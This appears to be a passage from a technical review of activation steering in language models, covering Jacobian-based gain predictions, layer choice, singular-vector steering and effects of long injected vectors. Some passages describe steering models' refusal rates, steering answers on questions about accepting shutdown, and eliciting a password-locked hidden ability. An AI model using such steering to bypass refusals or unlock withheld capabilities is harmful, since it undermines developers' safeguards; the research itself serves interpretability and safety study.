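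In GPT-2-large, the same 32 directions serve hundreds of prompts. We would expect a single prompt to need few directions, because a vector injected at one layer occupies just one direction at each later layer, so injections at all 36 layers can occupy at most 36 directions at the end. But this limit doesn't guarantee that different prompts will share the same directions. The poorer agreement in the smaller models probably means that signals there take more varied routes from prompt to prompt. Nettasinghe and Joseph suggest that wider networks respond more consistently, but they did not test this explanation. Agreement improves with model size on average, but not for every task.

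Their model contains no eigenvalues or singular values. It describes how one vector affects one output, and a different concept would need a different set of 32 directions. The largest model tested has fewer than a billion parameters. The output is an internal score, so the experiment does not show that the generated text would change.

### Spreading the injection over several layers

The predicted gains can also be used to decide how much to inject at each layer. If h(k) is the gain at layer k and u(k) is the amount added there, the total effect of small injections is the sum of h(k)u(k). Nettasinghe and Joseph define energy as the sum of the squared amounts, and find that making u(k) proportional to h(k) reaches a target effect with the least energy. The table compares this schedule with three simpler ones for a hypothetical network whose three layers have gains of 1, 2 and 3, with a target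 effect of 14.

| Schedule | Amounts added | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the gains | 1, 2, 3 | 14 |
| Equal at every layer | 2.33, 2.33, 2.33 | 16.3 |
| Only the layer with the highest gain | 0, 0, 4.67 | 21.8 |
| Only the layer with the lowest gain | 14, 0, 0 | 196 |

In GPT-2-large itself, the proportional schedule needed the least energy, or tied for the least, on every task and target. Equal injection often needed two to five times as much, and steering only at the last layer frequently needed about ten times as much.

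The comparison depends on the definition of energy. Under this one, adding one unit uses the same energy at every layer. But Aubry and colleagues found that activations grow with depth in most trained models, so one unit is a much larger relative change in an early layer than in a late one. A definition based on relative size would favour later injections.

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, applied Jacobians to a wider range of models. They compute each layer's Jacobian once, at the average activation for prompts that show the desired behaviour. A standard method from control theory, the linear quadratic regulator, then works backwards from the last layer to balance the error in the concept's strength against the amount of steering. It gives a matrix K for each layer. During generation, the model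 adds

(β − v·z)Kv

where z is the current activation, v is the concept direction and β is the target strength. The injection shrinks as the activation approaches the target.

Skifstad and colleagues found that this method outperformed the other steering methods they tested on toxicity, truthfulness and refusal. They also found that Jacobians at different activations in the same layer are strongly correlated, which would explain why one Jacobian per layer is enough. Part of that correlation may come from the identity term in every layer's Jacobian. The method measures and corrects its remaining error at each layer, so its steering results are only indirect evidence that the Jacobians predict gains accurately.

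### Sensitivity to random perturbations

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured amplification without choosing a direction. At each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers, Billa added ten random vectors one at a time, each 1% as long as the activation. The sensitivity is the average change in the output scores divided by the length of the added vector. If G is the Jacobian from that layer to the scores and d is the number of dimensions, the sensitivity is roughly

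√((σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_d²)/d)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of G. This is a true spectral measurement, because neither the steering vector nor the target word affects it.

Billa compared sensitivity with readability, which does involve the correct answer. Readability is measured with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the activation at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. A concept's readability at that layer is the share of prompts for which the top-ranked word is the correct answer. Billa combines sensitivity and readability with a third measure in the Linear Accessibility Profile. The third measure is how much better a small trained network can recover the answer.

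Billa tested the profile by steering prompts towards a chosen answer with a difference-of-means vector and recording the change in that answer's probability. The first two numeric columns give rank correlations across layers. The last column shows how strongly readability and steering are still related after controlling for depth.

| Type of prompt | Sensitivity and steering | Readability and steering | Readability and steering, controlling for depth |
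|---|---|---|---|
| Word changes, such as opposites | −0.74 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Sequences | −0.83 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | −0.99 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Analogies | −0.92 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Geography | −0.73 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| All together | −0.71 | 0.78 | 0.51 |

Steering thus worked best where random perturbations had the least effect. Depth could explain much of this pattern. On arithmetic prompts, sensitivity fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, while steering generally worked better in later layers. Billa reports controlling for depth only in the analysis of readability.

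Measuring sensitivity per unit of vector length also makes a negative correlation more likely. The final normalisation divides the activation by its length, so if activations grow with depth, a vector of fixed length affects the scores less at later layers. But Billa did not scale the difference vectors to a fixed length. Their lengths ranged from 2.4 to 149 units across concepts, and probably grow with depth as well. A layer can therefore have a low sensitivity per unit and still respond strongly to its own long steering vector.

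The last layer helps test whether sensitivity merely tracks depth. On arithmetic prompts, sensitivity jumped to 1,469 at that layer, and steering had practically no effect. If steering had improved at every layer until the last and then dropped to its lowest value, its rank correlation with depth would be only about 0.78. Its correlation with sensitivity was −0.99, so sensitivity appears to contain some information that depth does not. Readability did not predict the failure, because the logit lens still found the right answer for 57% of arithmetic prompts at the last layer. Billa's practical rule is now to choose the most readable layer other than the last. For all five types of prompt, that layer was either the best one to steer or came within 1% of the best layer's effect.

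### Which concepts respond to steering?

Readability also predicts which concepts respond to steering. Billa's first attempt to compare concepts found no significant correlation (0.18), probably because the prompts differed in format and in the number of possible answers. Billa then built pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood, with matching templates and balanced numbers of prompts. In each of five models, across up to 24 of these pairs, a concept's highest readability at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect.

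Many of the concepts were unreadable at every layer and did not respond to steering, which raises the correlation. Among concepts with a readability above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models. Each of these correlations covers 9 to 14 concepts.

A layer can contain information that is not readable in this sense. For sequences such as the days of the week, a small trained network could recover the next item from layer 5 in 91% of prompts, but the logit lens did not reach even 10% until layer 19. Steering at the middle layer had no effect. A linear classifier could also tell the target prompts from the others with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including the early ones where steering did nothing. So even when two sets of activations can be separated, the direction between them may not influence the output.

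### Amplification along the path

The gain formula, Σ σᵢ(c·uᵢ)(vᵢ·s), shows why the two studies don't conflict. Random sensitivity depends on the amplification factors σᵢ, but steering gain also depends on the steering vector s and the output direction c.

Suppose s and c are both (1, 0). The cumulative Jacobian from an early layer multiplies the first coordinate by 0.2 and the second by 10, while the one from a late layer leaves both unchanged. The early layer has a random sensitivity of about 7.1 and a gain of 0.2, and the late layer has a sensitivity of 1 and a gain of 1. Ranking the layers by sensitivity gives the wrong order because the factor of 10 applies only to the second coordinate, which is zero in both s and c.

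Nettasinghe and Joseph's predictions work because they keep all three factors. Billa's explanation for readability simplifies the gain c·Ps to c·s by treating the steering vector as if it reached the output unchanged. To test this, Billa multiplied each steering vector by the unembedding and took the target word's score. That score had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the steering effect across concepts in three models.

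The shortcut also explains an exception. Even and odd numbers could often be distinguished with the logit lens (readability 0.27), but steering towards "odd" changed that word's probability by less than 0.01. When Billa multiplied the steering vector by the unembedding, "odd" ranked below more than 13,000 other words. The vector reflected a real difference between the prompts, but c·s was small.

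Ignoring the remaining layers is most reasonable near the end of the network, where few layers remain. All of Billa's factual concepts became readable only in about the last third of Gemma-2-2B. The remaining layers matter more for behaviours that respond to steering in earlier layers. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for instance, Billa could steer refusal from layer 8 of 16 onwards.

### Predictors based only on activations

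Several other studies try to predict steering success from the activations that produce the steering vector, without measuring propagation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) examined 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat. Each contains pairs of examples, one with the behaviour and one without. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences within pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of example were well separated along the steering vector.

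Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to 38 datasets and six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They define steerability as the slope of the line that relates steering strength to the score of the desired answer minus that of the undesired one. For weak steering, this slope is the gain multiplied by the length of the steering vector. Their best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio

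‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

where μ is the difference of means and Tr Σ₊ and Tr Σ₋ are the total variances of the two sets of activations. They also created artificial activations with a known concept direction and many interfering features, to see which measures indicate that the difference of means has found the right direction.

| Measure | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | Rank correlation with finding the true direction |
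|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Agreement of the pairs with the steering vector | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Ease of separating the two sets after random projection | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Number of dimensions the differences occupy | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.42 |

The signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.74 after controlling for either layer or dataset, so depth does not explain the correlation. The length of μ appears in both the predictor and the slope, which alone could make them correlate. On the personality datasets, however, the full ratio was a better predictor than its numerator or denominator alone in five of the six models.

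These measures assess the steering vector s in the gain formula. A noisy difference of means contains many irrelevant directions, and even a perfect path cannot turn them into the intended effect. The measures contain no information about P or c, which may be why they cannot explain failures like those in Billa's early layers.

### Choosing a layer from the activations

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used agreement between examples to shorten the search for a good layer. For each concept, 5 pairs of contrasting prompts were combined with 100 questions, giving 500 activation differences at the last token of the prompt. Agreement at each layer was the average cosine similarity between these differences. An automatic optimiser then tested combinations of layer and strength, using only the 15 layers with the highest agreement. On average across three model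 families, the search needed 39.8% fewer trials to come within 5% of its best result.

Some concepts remained difficult because the best direction changed from question to question, a property Robertson and colleagues call granularity. Granularity correlated with the number of trials (0.44) and with the best result found (−0.46), so a poor result can be due to the concept as well as the choice of layer.

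*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) favors layers where the differences are spread out. It treats each example pair's difference as a point and joins all the points with the shortest possible network of lines. The layer with the longest network scores highest. Shifting all the points together does not change the score, so the score does not depend directly on the average difference, which is the steering vector.

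They compared their choices with those of LayerNavigator, an earlier method that favours well-separated classes and consistent differences. The tests covered six personality traits and five models, with steering at one, two or three layers. The result depends on the version of the score.

| Version of the score | Better than LayerNavigator | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths and directions of the differences | 7 | 1 | 7 |
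| Directions only | 10 | 1 | 4 |

Nguyen and colleagues argue that LayerNavigator overlooks how much the differences vary in length, but the version that discards length did better. Its largest gains were in Qwen2.5-3B, where steering at three layers gave the desired answer an average probability of 80%, compared with 66% for LayerNavigator and 64% without steering. In the two larger Qwen models, this version was always within 2 percentage points of LayerNavigator.

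The directions-only score is high when the differences point in many directions, which is almost the opposite of Robertson and colleagues' criterion. The test format may partly explain this. Nguyen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and found that this format splits the differences into two groups unrelated to the personality trait. A layer can then have widely spread differences because it represents the answer options clearly. Robertson and colleagues scored open-ended text. Neither criterion is a safe general rule until someone tests both on the same tasks.

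### Crowded feature directions

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) made predictions using only the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. They steered with individual features and recorded the smallest strength that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They then compared this strength with the feature's average cosine similarity to the 50 nearest feature directions, a measure of how crowded its surroundings were.

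Features in crowded regions tended to need less steering strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 at its strongest, in a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-8B it was close to zero among the features that responded at all. Crowding could rank features but not predict the strength they required, since a regression on the crowding measures explained almost none of the variance.

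Effects on the output probably explain this too, because adding one feature's direction also adds a little of every similar direction. In the Gemma-2-9B layer, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as those of hard-to-steer features. Crowding may therefore help only when the neighbours promote the same behaviour.

### Do spectral measures add to these predictions?

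None of these activation and feature studies tested a Jacobian or a singular value alongside its own predictors. Billa's comparison comes closest, but random sensitivity added at most a warning about the last layer. We therefore don't know whether a spectral measure would improve a prediction that already included readability and the signal-to-noise ratio.

Measuring the effect of weak steering directly does not always predict the required strength better than crowding does. In one Gemma-2-2B experiment, Khan and colleagues measured how much each feature changed the refusal rate at a low strength. That change had a rank correlation of −0.34 with the strength required for the full effect, weaker than the −0.44 for crowding. Small changes in the refusal rate over 100 prompts are noisy, so a more precise measurement might have correlated more strongly.

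Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, instead followed the injected signal through the first few generated tokens. Their dataset contains 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts. They ran the same tokens through the model with and without steering and compared the activations at up to 15 layers after the injection. A classifier then used these differences to predict whether the full response would show too little of the concept, succeed or become incoherent. For difference-of-means vectors, the classifier's macro-F1, which weights the three outcomes equally, was about 0.72 out of 1 on concepts not in its training data.

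This shows that how a signal spreads gives useful information about the final text. But the classifier needs a short steered run for every setting, so it can detect success early but can't entirely replace steering experiments. It also uses properties of the vector, such as its strength, as well as measurements of propagation.

Spectral information may be more useful for improving a steering vector than for choosing a layer. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, computed the second derivatives of a loss with respect to the steering vector. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to a word that signals the desired behaviour. Leaving out a term that is usually small, the matrix of second derivatives is proportional to the average over prompts of

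GᵀSG

where G is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the output scores and S describes how the loss curves as those scores change. Its leading eigenvectors are therefore directions that later layers turn into large changes in the scores, weighted by how much those changes affect the loss.

Azizi and colleagues steered with only the part of each steering vector that lay along the 15 leading eigenvectors. This part pushed the model away from the desired behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs in each of the 36 combinations of model, task and layer. The result is weaker evidence against the amplified directions than it appears, because an eigenvector has no preferred sign. The part takes its sign from the original steering vector, which pointed the wrong way at most layers in three of the four tasks.

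They got a more useful result by removing that part from the vector. It typically accounted for only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the corrected vector pointed in almost the same direction as the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.974. Yet the corrected vector outperformed the original on open-ended text in all 25 conditions tested, across three tasks and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The test covers existing vectors at a chosen layer, so it does not show that the eigenvalues could have predicted the best layer or concept.

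## Do the most amplified directions make good steering vectors?

The direction that a Jacobian amplifies most is its first right singular vector, v₁. No other small injection of the same length causes a larger change at the Jacobian's output layer. If strong amplification were enough for strong steering, we could compute steering vectors from the network alone, without using contrasting prompts or choosing a concept first. Researchers have tried this with Jacobians at a single prompt and with Jacobians averaged over many prompts.

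### Finding the directions without the matrix

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the Jacobian between two layers has about 17 million entries for a single token, and computing them all takes thousands of backward passes. Power iteration finds the leading singular vectors without building the matrix. It starts from a random vector x and multiplies it repeatedly by JᵀJ. After k rounds the result is

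(JᵀJ)ᵏx = Σ σᵢ²ᵏ(vᵢ·x)vᵢ

The term with the largest singular value grows fastest, so the vector turns towards v₁. For the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.8), one round turns (1, 0) into (0.81, 4.5). Rescaled to length 1, this is (0.177, 0.984), which is already close to the exact v₁, (0.173, 0.985).

The speed depends on the ratio of σ₂ to σ₁. Five rounds shrink the second direction about 1,000-fold relative to the first if σ₂ is half of σ₁, but by only 40% if σ₂ is 95% of σ₁.

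Each round needs two products, Jv and then Jᵀ(Jv). Backpropagation gives Jᵀu for any vector u in one backward pass. Since v·(Jᵀu) equals u·(Jv), its gradient with respect to u is Jv, which takes one more backward pass to compute. Iterating on a set of vectors, and making them perpendicular to one another after every round, finds several singular vectors at once.

Ayyub and Strand steer with these vectors in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* and call the method Power Steering. Finding them for one pair of layers takes about as much compute as 15 forward passes, so it is practical to examine every pair in a model.

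### Power Steering

Ayyub tried the method on arithmetic in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without chat training. The prompt contained examples that gave only the final answer, followed by a new problem, such as finding a × b when a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7. The model tended to copy the pattern of the earlier answers and was right about 6% of the time. The best vector found by searching all 378 pairs of layers raised accuracy to 90% by making the model write out each step.

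The table shows how this vector, from the Jacobian between layers 7 and 25, and another successful one did in further tests.

| Steering | Similar to the original prompt | Two-digit addition | Three variables | Several operations in a row | Easy word problems | Hard word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 0% | 6.2% | 11.2% | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| Vector for layers 7 to 25 | 80.0% | 71.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 94.4% | 68.0% |
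| Vector for layers 9 to 18 | 82.5% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 54.0% |

The gains on new types of problem make it unlikely that the search picked a vector that worked by chance. But the model did not learn arithmetic from the vectors, since it could already multiply correctly 97.5% of the time when asked directly. Accuracy fell on hard word problems, perhaps because Ayyub had tuned the steering strength for the other format.

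Both good vectors ranked second in amplification for their pair of layers, and Ayyub classed the top-ranked vectors as bad. The model's own activity separated good vectors from bad ones better than the singular values did. On the original type of problem, the feed-forward network's output at the injection layer had a component along the first good vector 3.7 times as large as its component along a random vector. The ratio was 2.2 for the second good vector, and 0.3 and 0.2 for the top-ranked vectors. These results cover only two pairs of layers, which is too few to establish a rule.

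Ayyub and Strand then compared Power Steering with the usual difference of means and with a nonlinear search for vectors that strongly affect a later layer. They tested the methods on Qwen3-14B, using seven sets of questions about risks from advanced AI. Power Steering was close to the nonlinear search when judged by the scores of the possible answers, but the search had a modest advantage in generated text. Both methods steered more strongly than the difference of means, and their vectors transferred better from one set of questions to another.

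This is weaker support for singular values than it seems. In an earlier test on the same model, using questions about whether an AI should accept being changed or shut down, Ayyub computed twelve singular vectors and chose one by its effect on the answers. That vector was near the bottom of the ranking. The difference of means offered only one candidate, which never stopped the model from choosing an answer, whereas the other methods often did at high strengths.

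### What the ranking predicts

The most amplified direction at a given layer depends little on where we measure the response. For one prompt in Qwen3-8B, the top vectors for layers 14 to 19 and layers 14 to 27 had a cosine similarity of 0.96. We would expect this if the first few layers already amplify one direction far more than the rest. For example, if layers 14 to 19 amplify the top vector v₁ tenfold and leave perpendicular signals at their original length, the layers after 19 could change the ranking only by amplifying some other signal at least ten times as much as the one v₁ produces. The stability also fits the low-rank bottleneck in products of layer Jacobians.

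The top directions at different source layers differed, even when they had the same effect on the output. They may still be one signal at different stages, because a signal's direction changes as it passes through the layers. One could test this by carrying the top direction at layer 7 forward to layer 14 and comparing it with the top direction there.

When Ayyub measured how much each vector changed the model's predicted probabilities, lower-ranked vectors sometimes changed them most. This is consistent with the gain formula, because a singular value describes only the response at the target layer, and the output also depends on how later layers transform that response. Some large changes in the probabilities affected only the formatting of the output.

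The ranking becomes unreliable below about fifth place. The singular values there were nearly equal, so power iteration could not separate the vectors cleanly, yet some of these vectors steered well. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, and Ayyub's survey of all layer pairs tested only one sign of each, so it may have missed other effective vectors.

### Earlier nonlinear searches

Power Steering simplifies a method by Mack and Turner, which *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* introduced in 2024. Let Δ(θ) be the change at a later layer when we add the vector θ at an earlier one. In its simplest form, the method fixes a length R and uses gradient ascent to look for the unit vector v that maximises ‖Δ(Rv)‖². For small R, Δ(Rv) is approximately RJv, so

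‖Δ(Rv)‖² ≈ R²vᵀJᵀJv

The right-hand side is largest when v = v₁. Power Steering therefore solves the version of the problem in which R is very small.

The original search used larger values of R. For most prompts, the vectors learned at intermediate values changed the text but left it fluent. Random vectors of the same length usually either rephrased the original answer or left it unchanged. In Qwen-1.8B-Base, a vector learned from one arithmetic prompt raised accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%. But in an experiment with 32 learned vectors in a larger model, most also only rephrased the answer, although the search had selected every one for its effect on a later layer.

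Mack's next method, deep causal transcoding, models the direction of each change as well as its size. It approximates Δ(Rv) by

Σ αⱼ φ(aⱼ·v) bⱼ

Each input direction aⱼ has its own output direction bⱼ and strength αⱼ. The function φ is fixed. If φ(x) = x and the directions are perpendicular, the best fit is the singular value decomposition of J. A quadratic φ fits the second derivatives instead, and an exponential φ fits derivatives of every order.

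The reason for going beyond the linear version is that singular vectors must be perpendicular, while the directions a network reads need not be. Suppose the later layers read the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and write each to a separate output. These two directions are then the rows of J. Its most amplified direction is (0.894, 0.447), halfway between them, and steering with it activates both outputs equally. To activate only the first output, we need (0.8, −0.6), which is not a singular vector.

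In Mack's experiments, the exponential version found the directions that transferred best to new prompts, and the exact Jacobian's singular vectors were the least useful. A cruder calculation, which first compressed the later layer's response to 32 random dimensions, often gave better vectors than the exact one. This suggests that amplification alone doesn't make a good steering vector. In a model trained to do mathematics well only when given a password, the exponential version's best vector partly recovered the hidden ability, raising accuracy without the password from 3% to 23%.

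### Averaging over many prompts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which Wang and Reid applied to Mamba. The lens vector for a word with output vector w is J̄ᵀw, where J̄ is the Jacobian averaged over many prompts and over a token's effects on itself and on later tokens. A lens vector is a mixture of amplified directions chosen for one particular output, as is Pᵀc, the best steering vector at a single prompt. Power Steering instead uses each vᵢ on its own.

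Averaging changes which directions count as amplified. Ostrow and colleagues show that the largest singular value of J̄ is the maximum, over all unit vectors v, of

a(v)·ρ_τ(v)·ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average length of the response to v, ρ_τ is the share of that length that survives averaging over later tokens, and ρ_c is the share that then survives averaging over prompts. Suppose one direction causes a response of length 10 on each of 1,000 prompts, but the responses are all at right angles to one another. Their average has length 0.32. A direction that causes the same response of length 2 on every prompt keeps its full length when averaged, so it ranks far above the first despite being weaker on each prompt.

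Ostrow and colleagues tested the lens's leading directions on new text in four open models. These directions produced larger and more consistent responses than random directions did. The directions in which activations vary most also produced large responses, but these followed rank order much less closely.

An average Jacobian can give the correct average gain even when it misrepresents the singular values at individual prompts, because the gain is linear in the Jacobian and singular values are not. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, derive the average gain for a vector δ added at every token. To first order, and ignoring the rescaling in the final normalisation, the average change in a word's score is proportional to the dot product of δ with that word's lens vector, however much the Jacobians differ between prompts.

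Murphy and Brostow tested the lens vectors in 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. About halfway through each network, they added the lens vector for one of 300 words, scaled to the typical length of an activation. In 18 of the models, 92% to 100% of these words rose to first place among 1,500 candidates. In Qwen3-8B only 52% did, but 98.7% did when they added the vectors at 73% of the network's depth.

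The lens also predicts what steering towards one word does to the others. When we steer towards a word with output vector w, the predicted change in the score of a word with output vector w′ is proportional to

(J̄ᵀw′)·(J̄ᵀw) = Σ σᵢ²(uᵢ·w′)(uᵢ·w)

The singular values appear squared because the lens vector already contains one factor of σᵢ and the network's amplification adds another. Across the 19 models, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured changes, compared with at most 0.04 after shuffling the words. This is good evidence that a linear formula can predict the side effects of real steering, even with long injected vectors. It is less clear how much the singular values contribute. Related words tend to have similar output vectors, so w′·w alone might predict some of the pattern. The shuffling test can't rule this out, because shuffling the words also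 removes that similarity.

### Swapping concepts with lens vectors

Gurnee and colleagues used lens vectors to replace one concept with another in Claude models. They measured an activation's coordinates along the two concepts' lens vectors, swapped the two coordinates, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Sonnet 4.5 completed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6, although neither word appears in the prompt. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

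They then looked at which part of an ordinary concept vector produces its effect. For each concept, they took the average activation on prompts about it and subtracted the average over other concepts. They approximated the resulting vector as a sum of 16 or 25 lens vectors with positive weights and called this sum its J-space component. The table shows how often a swap worked with each part. A swap worked in the naming task if the new concept entered the model's top five answers, and in the two-step task if the correct new answer came first.

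| Vectors used for the swap | Naming a concept | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space components | 59% | 61% |
| Remainders | 5% | 28% |
| Remainders, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component contained only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance in the naming task and roughly 10% to 15% in the two-step task, so most of a difference-of-means vector can contribute little to these answers. The last row suggests that the rest of the vector affected them mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

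The naming result is partly built in, because lens vectors are by definition the directions that make a model output particular words. The two-step result is stronger evidence, since the model has to use the new concept to produce a different word. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of its depth, so the two-step result is probably not explained by any trace of "8" in the lens vector for "spider".

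The network amplifies lens vectors as well. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward network responded about ten times as strongly to them as to random vectors of the same length. Gurnee and colleagues fed in each vector by itself, so the measurement is only a rough guide to how the network treats a perturbation added to a real activation.

The same swap can succeed on one task and fail on another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in one language and swapped that language's name for another's, such as "Spanish" for "French". The model then misidentified the passage's language when asked, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens detected the language's name about equally often in both cases. J̄ is the same matrix for every task, so neither its singular values nor its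 lens vectors could have predicted the difference.

A swap's success also depended on what the activation already contained. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used the same swap for several questions about a concept, for example asking for a country's capital, language and continent. The swap gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. In most failures, the activation had only a small component along the original concept's lens vector before the swap.

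### Strongly and weakly transmitted directions

In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) used the singular vectors of J̄ to divide the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B into two subspaces. The 1,536 input directions with the largest singular values form the live subspace, and the other 768 form the quiet subspace. They expected the live directions to contain more of the information about meaning.

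To test this, they trained simple classifiers on a few coordinates of either the full activation or the activation with its quiet part removed. On SAEBench, a benchmark that here covered 36 classification tasks, removing the quiet part improved accuracy at both layers they tested. The improvement appeared with anywhere from 768 to 1,792 live directions. On SAE Probes, a broader benchmark with 113 datasets, removal made little difference at layer 12 and helped slightly at layer 20.

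The baseline was the full activation, not a projection onto the same number of random or high-variance directions. Some of the gain could therefore come from the projection itself rather than from choosing directions with large singular values.

The benefit mostly disappeared when Noroozi and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. Their new type of autoencoder outperformed existing ones on SAEBench, but it usually did about as well with the full activation as with the live part. On SAE Probes, its advantage over existing autoencoders was marginal in both cases.

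The quiet subspace still affects the running model's predictions. Noroozi and colleagues replaced the activation with its live part and measured how much of the prediction-loss gap between a zeroed and an intact activation this recovered. The live part recovered 95% of the gap at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20. When they used an autoencoder's reconstruction of the live part, adding back the original quiet part raised the recovery from 89–94% to 99%.

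These experiments remove existing signals, so they do not measure how the model responds to a vector injected into either subspace. Effects that differ between prompts can cancel in J̄, so an injection along a quiet direction could still strongly affect a particular prompt.

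## What changes when the injected vector is large?

A Jacobian describes the response to a very small change. If we add a long vector v to an activation h, the exact change at a later layer is an average of Jacobians taken along the whole path from h to h + v:

f(h + v) − f(h) = ∫₀¹ P(h + tv)v dt

Here f is the map from the injection point to the later layer, and P(h + tv) is its cumulative Jacobian at each point on the path. The linear prediction Pv uses only the Jacobian at the starting point, t = 0, so it is accurate as long as the Jacobian barely changes along the path.

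Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, measured how far this linear range extends by shortening one token's activation at the input of Gemma-2-2B by a fraction ε and recording the change at other tokens and layers. The change was proportional to ε up to about 0.1, and Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL had a similar linear range. The texts were repeated sequences of random tokens. The perturbation was also gentle, because the first layer's normalisation removes changes in length. A vector that changes the activation's direction may therefore leave the linear range sooner.

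Nettasinghe and Joseph's accurate gain predictions used injections of length 0.1, well inside any such range. Practical steering vectors are often far longer.

### Normalisation and the growing stream

Each layer normalises the residual stream before using it. Leaving out learned scale factors, the layer receives the direction h/‖h‖, whose derivative is

(I − ĥĥᵀ)/‖h‖

where ĥ is the unit vector along h. The term in brackets removes any change of length, and the division by ‖h‖ makes a layer less sensitive when the stream is longer. For a long vector at right angles to h, the component of the normalised input along v is

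‖v‖/√(‖h‖² + ‖v‖²)

This rises in proportion to ‖v‖ at first but can never exceed 1.

The stream also grows with depth. If it starts at 100 units and grows by 4.5% per layer, roughly the average rate in GPT-2-XL, it reaches about 827 units after that model's 48 layers. The table shows vectors of three lengths added at the start. For simplicity, it assumes that the skip connection carries them unchanged and that the layers write what they would have written without them.

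| Length of v | Component along v in the first layer's input, linear prediction | Actual component | Component along the original activation | Component along v after 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

The longest vector leaves almost none of the original activation in the first layer's input. The shortest one keeps its full length, as an eigenvalue of 1 implies, but its share of the stream falls by about 4.3% per layer. A signal can therefore persist in the residual stream while fading from the inputs that the layers use.

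In this example, a vector makes up the same share of the final stream whether it is injected early or late, because the skip connection carries it to the end at the same length. An early injection makes up a larger share of the inputs to the layers in between, so it has more opportunity to change their outputs.

Normalisation also limits how much of a long vector a layer can cancel. If a layer's output is never longer than 20 units, steering can change that output by at most 40 units. The layer might remove a quarter of a 10-unit perturbation, but it can remove no more than 4% of a 1,000-unit one. Measurements of damping that use small perturbations, such as Dam and Gopalakrishnan's, may therefore overstate the fraction of a strong steering vector that layers remove.

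Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if one adds αv at every token and α grows without bound, the total contribution of the later layers stays bounded. The scores therefore approach those the model would give if its final activation were v alone, whatever the prompt. In gain terms, the scores no longer depend on P, only on the overlap between v and the output vectors. With α = 200 and a vector for "evil", the most probable next words included "horrifying", "terror" and "murderous".

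Between the linear range and this limit, the effect of steering on a single word's probability can reverse. In a simplified model without layers or normalisation, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most words rise to a peak and then fall as α increases. Words outside the target concept peak earlier than words within it, and the position of each peak depends on the prompt. They also observed this rise and fall in real language models. The gain measures only the slope at α = 0, which doesn't determine where the peak is.

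The result for prediction loss is similarly limited to small α. A perfectly trained model is already at its lowest loss, so the first-order effect of steering averages to zero and the loss rises in proportion to α². In the real models, the loss followed this curve near α = 0 and then flattened as the output stopped depending on the prompt.

### Vectors many times longer than natural changes

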